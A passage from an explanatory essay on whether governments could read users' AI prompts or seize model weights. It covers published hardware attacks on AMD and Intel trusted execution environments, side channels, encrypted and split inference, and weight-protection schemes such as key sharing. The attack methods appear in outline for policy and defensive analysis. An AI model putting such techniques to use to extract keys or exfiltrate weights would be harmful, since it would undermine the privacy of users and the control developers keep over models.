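The agency would still have to direct phones to its fake server, which usually requires help from the company that runs the service. With that help, the agency could see everyone's questions without tampering with thousands of machines, because one stolen key can make any number of fake servers pass as genuine. The relay and the blind-signed tokens would still hide who asked what.

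Past conversations are safer than new ones. The servers don't store them, and technicians normally have to switch a machine off to fit something under a memory module, which erases any keys held only in its memory. An agency that had spent months recording encrypted questions could not decrypt them this way. The risk is greater for a service whose servers share a long-lived key, as Google's Private AI Compute did at launch, because a fake server accepted into the group would get a key that phones trust everywhere.

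Model weights are at greater risk than old chats. In the arrangement described earlier, a key service releases the key to the weights when it receives an attestation from approved software. If the service accepted a forged attestation, it would send the key to the agency's machine. The agency would need to do this only once to get a permanent copy of the weights. A careful developer would make the service refuse any machine not on the developer's own list, but that does not help if the attacked machine is on the list.

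### A root secret taken by software

AMD's attestation keys depend on the version of the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip's security processor. AMD burns a root secret into each chip at the factory. At startup the chip hashes this secret repeatedly, fewer times for newer versions, and gives the firmware only the result. The value for version 20 is the hash of the value for version 21. Hashes cannot be reversed, so someone who hacks version 20 cannot pretend to have version 21.

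All of this depends on the root secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from Milan, the first AMD generation to support SEV-SNP. They used a flaw in the permanent startup code to run their own software on the security processor. AMD had mentioned the flaw in a 2021 security bulletin without technical detail. They then found that AMD had protected the root secret against reading but not against writing, which let them recover it. With the secret, they could forge a valid attestation for any firmware version.

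The attack requires administrator control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, which a data-centre operator can do over the network without physical access. AMD replied in April that it believed no action was necessary, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. Owners of Milan chips still have no fix, since no update can change the startup code. Services can refuse attestations from Milan chips, and Shen and Qin did not show that the attack works on newer generations.

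Software on the host can also get information from the parts of the processor it shares with the TEE, such as the caches that hold recently used data. Asad and colleagues list these side channels among the risks that SEV-SNP does not eliminate. In the 2026 study TDXRay, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a language model running in an Intel TEE. They did this without breaking the encryption, by watching which memory locations the software used as it split each prompt into tokens. A service could probably stop this particular leak by rewriting that step, but only if it knew about the leak.

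### What a government could ask of the chip maker

A government with power over the chip maker might not need these attacks. Intel and AMD sign the firmware that their chips accept, and they issue the certificates a phone uses to check that attestation keys are genuine. Asad and colleagues call this "concentrated trust in one" company instead of trust in many.

An agency could ask the maker to certify a key the agency had generated itself, or to hand over the secret keys of particular chips. In the post, the Ritual employee calls the second idea speculative but thinks the makers almost certainly keep the necessary material. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a paper on defending TEEs against physical attacks, supports this, stating that the maker knows either each chip's attestation key or the secret it comes from. To get chip keys, the government would seem to need a stronger power than the National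 Security Letter the employee suggests the FBI could use, since those letters cover identity and account records.

The agency could also ask the chip maker for signed firmware that copies data out of the TEE. As Shen and Qin describe AMD's design, the attestation key depends on the firmware's version number and not its contents, which lets AMD issue several releases under one number. A malicious release with the current number would apparently produce the same key as the legitimate one, so a phone could not tell them apart.

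Even with a certificate or a set of chip keys, the agency would need access to the traffic, so the cloud provider or the AI company would also have to cooperate. In the United States, one government has jurisdiction over the chip maker, the cloud provider, and the AI company. A foreign government would have to hack or infiltrate the chip maker, while the chip maker's home government could send it an order.

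No order of this kind to Intel, AMD or Nvidia is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none exists, because such an order would probably be secret and a well-made forgery looks genuine. The US government's minority stake in Intel adds little to this risk, since it does not let officials tell engineers to sign firmware. Informal pressure, which does not depend on owning shares, may matter more.

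Chip makers have a strong commercial reason to resist government requests to forge certificates. Foreign banks and governments buy confidential computing partly to avoid trusting American cloud companies, and many would leave if they learned of a forged certificate. This should deter a government from making routine requests, but it would matter less in a declared emergency.

### Would better defences stop a government that controls the site?

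#### Guards and witnesses

The chip makers say customers should choose well-guarded machines. AMD plans no fix for the TEE.fail attack (AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)). Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, along with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk.

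Large cloud companies guard their sites well. The Ritual employee says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. These would stop nearly any thief, but guards let in agents with a valid warrant, and the company's own technicians already have access.

A better argument for guarded sites is that many people would have to know about an attack, and any of them might talk. Somebody has to obtain the equipment, fit it to a live system and collect the results. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, has described its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She argues that a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. This is a reasonable defence against routine demands. When an officer serves a warrant for the nurse's conversation,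 Google has no readable copy to hand over, and the officer would have to persuade a court that Google must attack its own servers. Goodin found it unclear whether a government could compel that.

Secret orders weaken the argument by threatening whistleblowers with prosecution. Software attacks also weaken it because they need fewer people. One such attack uses the ACPI tables, which a host supplies at startup to describe its hardware and which can contain small programs. Some systems leave these tables out of the attestation, and researchers have used them to run their own code inside a protected virtual machine. According to the Ritual employee, Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables in its ordinary confidential virtual machines, so a customer could not easily spot a malicious table. A single insider with the right access might be able to carry out this attack.

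#### Checking where a machine stands

A standard attestation shows what code a chip is running but not where the chip is. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key in a basement and present it as a machine in a Google data centre. Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, published a defence called TEE Anchor in September 2026:

1. The organisation that runs a data centre reads the unique number of each processor from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
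2. It issues its own certificate for that number.
3. The user's software carries out the usual attestation, then checks that the number in it matches one of the organisation's certificates.

A key stolen from a different machine does not work, because the maker's certificate ties each key to one processor number. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. An organisation can cancel a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects tampering.

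Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and a government that controls the site is such an attacker. If agents extract a key from a real Google server, every check succeeds because that server's number is already on Google's list. The government could also order the organisation to certify a machine in a government laboratory. With the chip maker's help, it could get a certificate that ties a listed number to a key the government holds.

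*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft standard for a similar system that Intel has proposed for its own chips. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that do not fully trust one another, adds a processor to its list only after a majority vote, and its members may inspect the machine in person. This makes it much harder for an official to get a fake machine listed by giving an order to one company, particularly if the members are in different countries. These checks do not protect a machine that agents open after the members have approved it.

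Location checks still make a government's work harder, because an agency cannot do everything in its own building with a server it bought. It has to involve the owner of a particular site or the chip maker, so more people learn of the operation.

#### Stronger memory encryption

Software can hide some of the repetition by storing a changing random number beside each piece of data, so that the same data looks different each time. TEE.fail suggests eight bytes of counter for every eight bytes of data. This would suit a signing key but would double the space a model's weights take up.

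Intel's newer server processors have a mode that detects altered memory. Intel recommends it as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. The mode does not prevent replay of old memory contents, or attacks like TEE.fail that only observe memory traffic. AMD now checks for redirected addresses at startup, but Battering RAM starts redirecting them after that check.

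A proper repair needs new processors, because Intel has indicated that it cannot update the encryption circuits in existing ones. Intel told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of running servers, and Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for it. Such a chip would stop agents with a thousand dollars' worth of equipment, but a well-funded state laboratory might still succeed by other means. Shen and Qin cite earlier research that extracted secrets from three generations of AMD chips by disturbing their voltage at the right moment. Better memory encryption would also not change what someone holding the maker's signing keys could do.

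#### Evidence from several makers

Apple already requires attestation from two vendors for its servers in Google Cloud. If both checks are tied to the same machine, someone who steals an Intel key must also defeat another company's attestation. TEE.fail shows why that tie matters, because its attack used a genuine Nvidia GPU report from a different machine.

The rule is weaker against the American government, since all the vendors are American. Officials would need several companies to cooperate instead of one, and any of them could refuse or go to court, but all of them would be within the government's reach.

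Running the service in several countries can make privacy worse. The Ritual employee points out that if a server in each country can read prompts, a government needs to compromise only the one in its own territory to read the prompts sent there. To prevent this, the servers would have to split each prompt so that no single server could read it, as the next section discusses. A user could instead insist on evidence from both an American chip maker and a foreign one. Arm, a British company, has designed a TEE for servers, but no production hardware was available when Sakurai tested TEE Anchor in 2026, so he had to use an emulator.

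## Can encryption replace trust in the hardware?

Confidential inference still relies on a chip that decrypts the user's question, so government agents who gain access to the chip or its maker may be able to read the question. Two cryptographic methods avoid this. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, and multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Neither requires trusting the chip maker, but both are still far too slow for a service like ChatGPT.

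### Adding two numbers the server cannot see

Suppose the nurse wants a server to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. Her phone picks a secret number, 57, and never sends it. In all their arithmetic, the phone and server keep only the remainder after division by 1,000.

1. To encrypt 3, the phone picks a random number, 412. It multiplies 412 by the secret (23,484, which leaves 484), adds 300 for the message and adds a small random error of 2. It sends the pair (412, 786).
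2. To encrypt 4, it picks 845 and does the same with an error of 3. It sends (845, 568).
3. The server adds the pairs and returns (257, 354).
4. The phone multiplies 257 by 57, which leaves 649, and subtracts that from 354. The result is 705. It rounds this to 700 and reads off the answer, 7.

Without the errors, anyone who knew a few of the messages could solve for the secret with ordinary algebra. Real systems also use thousands of secret numbers, because an attacker could find the single one in this example by trying all thousand possible values.

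Servers can also multiply encrypted numbers, by a more complicated method, but the errors accumulate. In this example they came to 5, and once they pass 50 the phone rounds to the wrong answer. Multiplication makes them grow much faster than addition does. The server therefore has to stop regularly for bootstrapping, in which it uses an encrypted copy of the phone's secret to carry out the decryption steps while everything stays encrypted. This produces a fresh encryption of the same message with a small error. According to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use*, cryptographers waited thirty years before Craig Gentry showed that such a system was possible.

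### Why language models are a hard case

Most of a language model's work is multiplying and adding, which suits homomorphic encryption, but the model also has non-linear steps such as softmax. Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that sum to one, which requires exponentials and a division. CKKS, the usual encryption scheme for this work, can only add and multiply, so engineers replace each non-linear function with a polynomial that approximates it. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is close to eˣ when x is 1 (2.67 against 2.72) but far off when x is 5 (39 against 148). A wider range of inputs needs a longer polynomial, which means more multiplications and more bootstrapping.

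A few of the numbers inside a language model are much larger than the rest, and the polynomial has to cover the whole range. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, narrowed this range by mixing the numbers reversibly, which can turn 0, 0, 0 and 10 into four numbers of size 5. They also put fixed tokens in front of the prompt to absorb some of the largest values. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, found that non-linear steps still took more than 70 per cent of the time an earlier system needed to generate a token. Their system handles some of these steps, such as the division in softmax, with a second encryption scheme that looks up answers in a table. This cut the time for one softmax from 44.1 seconds to 22.2.

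Encryption also makes data larger. In the toy example, each digit became two three-digit numbers. Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times in both time and size. Packing thousands of values into each encrypted block reduces this overhead considerably, but it remains large. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used 58.9 gibibytes of GPU memory to read a 128-token prompt. The model's weights normally take up about 16 gibibytes.

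### The best published speeds

Most recent tests run Llama-3-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens, or roughly 100 words. In December 2025 the best-known system, *Cerium* (2025), took 134 seconds to process such a prompt on eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs, according to conference slides by Park and colleagues. By November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had cut this to 21.6 seconds on eight workstation cards.

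| Source | Model | Hardware | Reading the prompt | Each output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | 33 s |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366.4 s | not given |
| Yu and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | not given | 5.18 min |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | not given |
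| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s | not given |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 slides | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX 5090 | 15 s | 1 s |

For comparison, Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B inside a TEE on ordinary Intel processors at well under 200 milliseconds per token, so a 300-token answer would take less than a minute. The same answer would take two and three-quarter hours at 33 seconds per token, or five minutes at the one second per token given in the slides. The slides do not break down the one-second figure, which is 33 times faster than the January result from the team that presented them.

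Speed figures for encrypted inference are hard to compare across teams. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) reported less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU, but when the ROSETTA team rebuilt the system and ran it on an A100, it took more than eight minutes. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru et al., 2026), a survey of the field, estimates that encrypted inference is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference and calls it impractical for many interactive uses. The models in these tests are also much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

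Some of the speed comes from encrypting less. Only a fifth of the systems in the survey ran an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. Park and colleagues' January system accepts 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128, assuming the earlier ones are harmless to expose. If the nurse uploaded her hospital's contract and then asked an encrypted question about strikes, the company could read the contract and perhaps guess the question.

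Adding GPUs gives diminishing returns. In tests by You et al., eight GPUs processed the prompt less than four times as fast as one, because some steps have to wait for others and the GPUs spend time exchanging data.

Dedicated chips have not changed this yet. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip that does homomorphic arithmetic about 5,000 times faster than Intel's best general-purpose processors. Heracles closes less of the 10,000-fold gap than this comparison implies, because GPUs are already much faster than general-purpose processors. ROSETTA, for example, ran 26 times faster on one GPU than on a processor. One of Intel's demonstrations checked a digitally cast vote, a far smaller job than running a language model. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes the chip as more of a proof of concept than a useful accelerator. The gains in the table came from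 better software on GPUs that anyone can buy.

### Splitting a prompt between two servers

Multi-party computation splits a prompt between servers so that no single server can read it. Suppose one number in the nurse's prompt is 12, and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 100. Her phone picks a random number, 75, and sends it to server A. It sends 37 to server B, because 75 + 37 = 112, which leaves 12. To multiply the 12 by a model weight of 3, each server multiplies its own number by 3, so A gets 25 and B gets 11. The phone adds these results and gets 36, which is 3 × 12. Each server receives only a random number, so even unlimited computing power would not help it find the 12.

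This works easily when the servers multiply hidden numbers by weights they both know. To multiply two hidden numbers or carry out a non-linear step, they have to exchange disguised intermediate values repeatedly in every layer of the model. Fan and colleagues consider this traffic the main overhead of such systems. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists two systems from 2023, PUMA and BumbleBee, which took 200 and 832 seconds respectively for a single token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

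The protection disappears if the servers collude, since anyone with both numbers can add them. Two companies that would never collude willingly may still have to obey the same government, which could order each of them to save its half of the nurse's prompt. Running both servers at one cloud provider is worse, because one order is enough. Putting the second operator in a country whose courts and intelligence services do not cooperate with the first's reduces this risk, but it slows the system because every exchange has to travel between the two countries. If both servers delete their halves after each answer, a government that later gains control of them gets only new conversations.

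### SpliTEE, a compromise with the hardware

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) uses an Intel TEE but keeps the GPU outside it. Like the method of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, it sends disguised numbers to an ordinary GPU and removes the disguise inside the TEE. The disguise is random noise, and the amount is set using differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what data can reveal. Roughly, for any two prompts, it limits how much more likely the GPU is to see given data under one than under the other, and a parameter, ε, sets that limit. When ε is 0.1, the likelihoods differ by at most about 10 per cent, but when it is 10, they can differ by a factor of about 22,000.

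More noise gives more privacy but reduces accuracy. A computer that stores seven significant digits and adds 1,000,000 to 1.234567 gets 1,000,001. Subtracting the million leaves 1, so the digits after the decimal point are lost. SpliTEE therefore caps the noise at a level where such rounding errors do not harm the model's answers, which gives a weaker privacy guarantee than fully encrypting the numbers would. An older system, Slalom, does encrypt them, but first has to convert them to whole numbers, which also reduces accuracy.

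In tests on models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, SpliTEE was nearly twice as fast as running everything inside the Intel TEE, and up to 43 per cent faster than Slalom. Without noise, an attacker who saw the GPU's data could reconstruct almost 80 per cent of a prompt. With noise, the same attack did little better than guessing common words. This is good evidence that the noise protects against this attack, though a cleverer one might do better.

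SpliTEE assumes that the GPU's operator follows the protocol and that nobody can see inside the TEE. An agency with the memory-bus equipment described in the previous section could look for the prompt in the TEE, where it is not disguised. SpliTEE mainly suits operators who do not have Nvidia's confidential GPUs, because those lose only a few per cent of their speed.

### What agents get if they seize every server

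With homomorphic encryption, agents who seized every server would find encrypted questions, encrypted answers and the keys for computing on them, but not the decryption key, which is on the nurse's phone. Opening the chips would not reveal it. This protects the data much better than a TEE, where the server holds the readable question for a few seconds.

The agents would still get the model, because the server in Fan and colleagues' system holds the weights unencrypted. With multi-party computation, agents who controlled both servers would get the questions being processed and any saved halves of earlier questions.

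If agents ran the servers instead of removing them, they could also change the answers. Homomorphic encryption does not prove that the server ran the intended computation, so the nurse might get advice about strikes from a model the government had altered. In some known attacks, a dishonest server also sends malformed answers and learns about the key from how the user's software reacts. Fan and colleagues' security claims do not cover a server that breaks the protocol.

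Like confidential inference, these methods do not hide account details or timing, and police can still look for the question on the nurse's phone. Fan and colleagues treat prompt length and running time as public. Because the server does a round of work for each new token, it can usually count the tokens in the answer too. *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026) surveyed systems that combine private inference with document search and found none that stays confidential from query to answer.

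### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

A state that taps a cable can store encrypted traffic in case it can decrypt it later. Text takes up so little space that keeping one person's chats for decades costs almost nothing. The home government has little need to do this with an ordinary chatbot, because it can ask the company for the chats. Stored traffic is more useful to foreign states, and against services that keep no records.

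A state that records encrypted traffic can read it later if it obtains the key. Some older systems encrypted every connection's key with one long-lived key on the server, so whoever got that key could read years of recorded traffic. In 2013 US courts ordered Lavabit, an encrypted e-mail service that Snowden used, to hand over the key protecting all its customers' traffic.

Modern connections use short-lived keys instead, and the server's long-lived key only proves its identity. The phone and the server agree on two public numbers, g and p. The phone picks a secret a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p, while the server picks a secret b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ, which becomes the key. Someone recording the connection sees the two remainders they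 sent but not a or b. Both sides delete their secrets afterwards, so a warrant or a raid a year later yields nothing that can decrypt the recording.

Deleting secrets does not help if the algorithm fails. A large enough quantum computer could work out a from gᵃ, which the recording contains. Nobody is publicly known to have such a machine. Quantum-resistant algorithms replace this step with a problem that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The main one, ML-KEM, which the US government standardised in 2024, relies on noisy equations much like those in the toy example above. Browsers and messaging apps often use it together with the older method, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Adding ML-KEM protects only traffic sent afterwards, so earlier recordings stay vulnerable.

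Homomorphic encryption already rests on noisy equations of this kind, so a quantum computer should not break it. Its weakness is more likely to be the key on the phone. The server computes with large keys derived from that key, so an app might keep the same keys for months to avoid uploading new ones. A state that had stored the nurse's encrypted questions could then seize her phone and read all of them, including those she had deleted. With multi-party computation, an agency that recorded the phone's connections to both servers and later broke the connections' encryption could add the two halves together without approaching either company.

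## Can model weights be stored so that no single party can hand them over?

Homomorphic encryption would hide a user's question from the company, but the servers would still hold the model's weights in readable form. An official who wants the weights needs only one person or firm able to hand them over. A company can store the weights so that handing them over takes several people, organisations or even countries. As far as is publicly known, AI developers require only the agreement of several of their own staff, because they designed their defences to stop thieves.

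### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights set out five security levels and defined each by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
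| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

A "standard" operation is one that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort.

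RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including an armed break-in and a military takeover. But most of its analysis of states assumes that a foreign state copies the weights in secret. RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder for companies whose own country's intelligence services have a history of operating domestically, but it does not say how much harder.

Following the advice for SL5 could even help the home government get the weights. RAND expects companies to need assistance from the national security community to reach this level, and an agency that helps design the storage system learns how it works and who can open it.

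### What the leading developers meet

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She wants the US government more involved, partly because it has classified intelligence about the attackers.

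According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks, and Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against those attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can, for example, replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone. The company argues that it might fall behind rivals that did not do the same, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group.

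The policy also recommends controls, for once AI can automate AI research, that would stop even the chief executive from bypassing a company's rules on using its models. These would matter a great deal against a government, since officials who threatened or persuaded the chief executive might still not get what they wanted. But this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic does not say that such controls exist.

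RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 down into 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to 12 months.

### Fewer copies, two approvals and a slow exit

The usual starting point is to keep few copies of the weights, store them on systems the company monitors closely, and give few people access. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this impractical. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights.

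Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to the weights, so a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice. The rule does not protect the weights from an official with a court order, because the company's managers can tell both people to approve.

Keeping the decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that never reveals it, does not stop a single party from handing over the weights, because the module will still decrypt them for an administrator acting under orders.

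Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre makes the weights slow to copy out, because they are so large. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and only 1 megabyte can leave each second, copying them out over the network would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The service could still work, because 1 megabyte a second carries about 250,000 tokens of text, enough for 5,000 people to each receive 50 tokens a second.

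A thief could cut the wait to six days by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which makes the model slightly worse. RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of them in May 2025, and by August 2026 it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

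Agents who control the building don't need the network to take the weights. They can carry out the machines or copy the weights, since 2 terabytes fits on a drive smaller than a credit card. If the company has encrypted the drives, the agents also need the key, and they can order whoever controls it to use it. To stop them, the company would have to make sure that nobody in the building could decrypt the weights alone.

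### Splitting a key into shares

Threshold key sharing divides a key among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, which relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The company picks a random slope, 3, and uses the rule f(x) = 7 + 3x. It gives one share to each of three holders:

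- Anna gets f(1) = 10.
- Bruno gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- Chiara gets f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

The company then deletes the key and the slope. Anna and Bruno can recover the key together. Their shares differ by 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 in this arithmetic, so the slope is 3. Anna's share is one step past the key, so the key is 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair recovers the same key.

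Anna learns nothing about the key from her share alone. A key of 0 with a slope of 10 would produce her share, and so would a key of 1 with a slope of 9. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the company chose the slope at random, so every key remains equally likely. Real systems use keys of about 77 digits. To require three holders instead of two, the company uses a curve with an x² term.

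This secrecy does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of encryption, though officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. No such discovery could extract 7 from Anna's share, but one might break the encryption on the weights themselves or on the messages that delivered the shares.

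Holders can also refresh their shares, which helps against an agency that collects them slowly. They add a second random line that passes through zero, such as 5x. Anna's share becomes 4, Bruno's becomes 1 and Chiara's becomes 9, but the key is still 7. If agents stole Anna's old share last year and Bruno's new one today, they would calculate 8 instead of 7. This works only if the holders delete their old shares.

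Combining the shares of a key briefly puts the whole key on one computer. In threshold decryption, each holder instead uses their share to compute part of the decryption, and software combines these parts to unlock a particular file. The shares themselves are never combined, so the holders can approve one use without giving anyone the power to approve later ones.

### Putting the holders in different countries

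If Anna, Bruno and Chiara all work for the company in California, one order can reach all three. Suppose instead that the company keeps one share, a foundation in Switzerland holds another and a university in Brazil holds the third. The US government can order the company to use its share, but it still needs help from the foundation or the university.

The number of shares needed to open the weights also determines how many refusals or accidents would lock them for good.

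| Arrangement, one holder per country | Countries whose holders must help to open the weights | Holders whose loss or refusal locks them |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five holders to cooperate gives the most protection against a single government, but it also lets any of the five governments shut the model down by ordering its own holder to refuse. Requiring only three is a more sensible balance, since the model stays usable if two holders disappear.

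The holders have to be independent of the company. A foreign subsidiary is a poor choice because a US court can order the parent company to produce what it controls abroad. An independent Swiss foundation can refuse, but the United States could threaten it with sanctions or arrest its director during a visit. The United States could also ask the Swiss authorities for help. They would be more likely to agree in a murder case than in a dispute over who may run a model, though a close US ally might help in both.

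These pressures take time and involve foreigners whom a US gag order does not easily bind. The arrangement therefore does well on durability, since several parties must agree and outsiders would probably hear about it. It is less durable if the holders' governments all belong to one alliance.

Moving the holders abroad achieves little if the equipment stays in the home country. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, uses a similar scheme to protect the master key for the internet's address directory. Volunteers from many countries each control access to a smart card, and at least three must attend before staff can use the key. But both sites where ICANN keeps the key and the cards are in the United States. When a lock failed at the California site in 2020, a locksmith drilled into the safe. US agents could do the same, although they would still have to defeat the tamper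 protection on the devices inside or make staff operate them.

Several governments could also build a frontier model together and each hold a share. Shared control of a dangerous system has a Cold War precedent: from 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only with both a British officer's key and an American officer's key. Joint control is harder to maintain over model weights. Every missile launch needed both keys, but a government that gets the decrypted weights once can keep a copy and use it without its partners. The country hosting the data centre has the best opportunity to do this. Its partners could station inspectors there, who could at least alert them.

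### The running cluster

Splitting the decryption key into shares protects stored weights, but a server must decrypt the weights before the model can answer a user. Once the people holding the shares approve a start-up, the decrypted weights remain in the server's memory, and government agents who gain access to the server don't need any shares to obtain them.

Frequent approvals would help, but a large service runs on thousands of servers, some of which restart every day, and people cannot give approval each time a server starts. The company would probably automate the approvals, so the holders would be trusting software that somebody else operates. That software could check that each server was running approved code inside a TEE before contributing a share of the key. Agents who controlled the site would then have to attack the chip to get the weights.

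Old copies of the weights are another weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that insecure backups may defeat the protection of a running model. A researcher's forgotten copy from the last week of training would let an official get the weights without the three holders.

A government may not need to extract the weights. Agents who take over a running cluster and keep the power on can use the model until something forces a restart. They can also train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make another model measurably better at risky tasks. An agency with thousands of staff using Claude could collect that many within days, though the resulting model would probably be weaker than the original.

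### Models that nobody holds whole

The weights would be harder to seize if no machine ever had all of them. A large model works in stages, each passing its results to the next, so different organisations can run different stages. The obvious attack is to join the network, copy one stage, leave, and come back under another name to copy the next.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence developed at Pluralis Research, a company that works on training models across many owners' computers. Neighbouring stages of the model periodically change their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. If their shared random number is 2, the first weight doubles to 12, the second halves to 2.5, and the result is still 30. If the next random number is 5, the weights become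 60 and 0.5. An attacker who copied the 12 before this change and the 0.5 after it gets 6 instead of 30. In a real model the random number is a table with millions of entries, and the stages discard it after each change.

In tests on two small language models, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the output. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to response time and 10 per cent to GPU memory. The team also considered an attacker who had collected every stage of a model with about a billion parameters, but at different times. Repairing the mismatched pieces by further training took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. That falls short of the goal set by an earlier proposal, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), that extraction should cost more than training a new model.

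The protection depends heavily on how many machines the attacker controls. Suppose a model has 10 stages with 5 copies of each, and 1,000 machines take turns running them. By the paper's formulas, an attacker with 10 machines could collect every stage in about 20 rounds if the weights never changed. If the weights changed every round, the attacker's chance of success over a million rounds (almost a year) would be about 0.6 per cent. Even with those changes, an attacker with 50 machines would probably succeed within the first day.

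Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker has more than a small fraction of the machines. These assumptions are reasonable for a network of volunteers facing a thief. But a government that could give orders to one large cloud company might control far more than 5 per cent of the machines, and could copy all the stages at once. To prevent this, the operators would have to be spread over several countries, which slows the model down. The paper cites an earlier system that ran a 70-billion-parameter model across volunteers' computers at up to 6 tokens a second.

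The experiments simulated the network on single machines and used models hundreds of times smaller than the largest commercial ones. The model would also have to be divided from the start, since a company that trained it in one place would already have a complete copy.

If the method worked at full scale, it would also remove some useful controls. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect the weights or switch the model off, which might help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. Even a court with a good reason to stop the model could not do so. Multi-party computation could hide both the weights and the prompt by splitting them between servers, but it is even slower than the versions that hide only the prompt.

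### Destroying the weights

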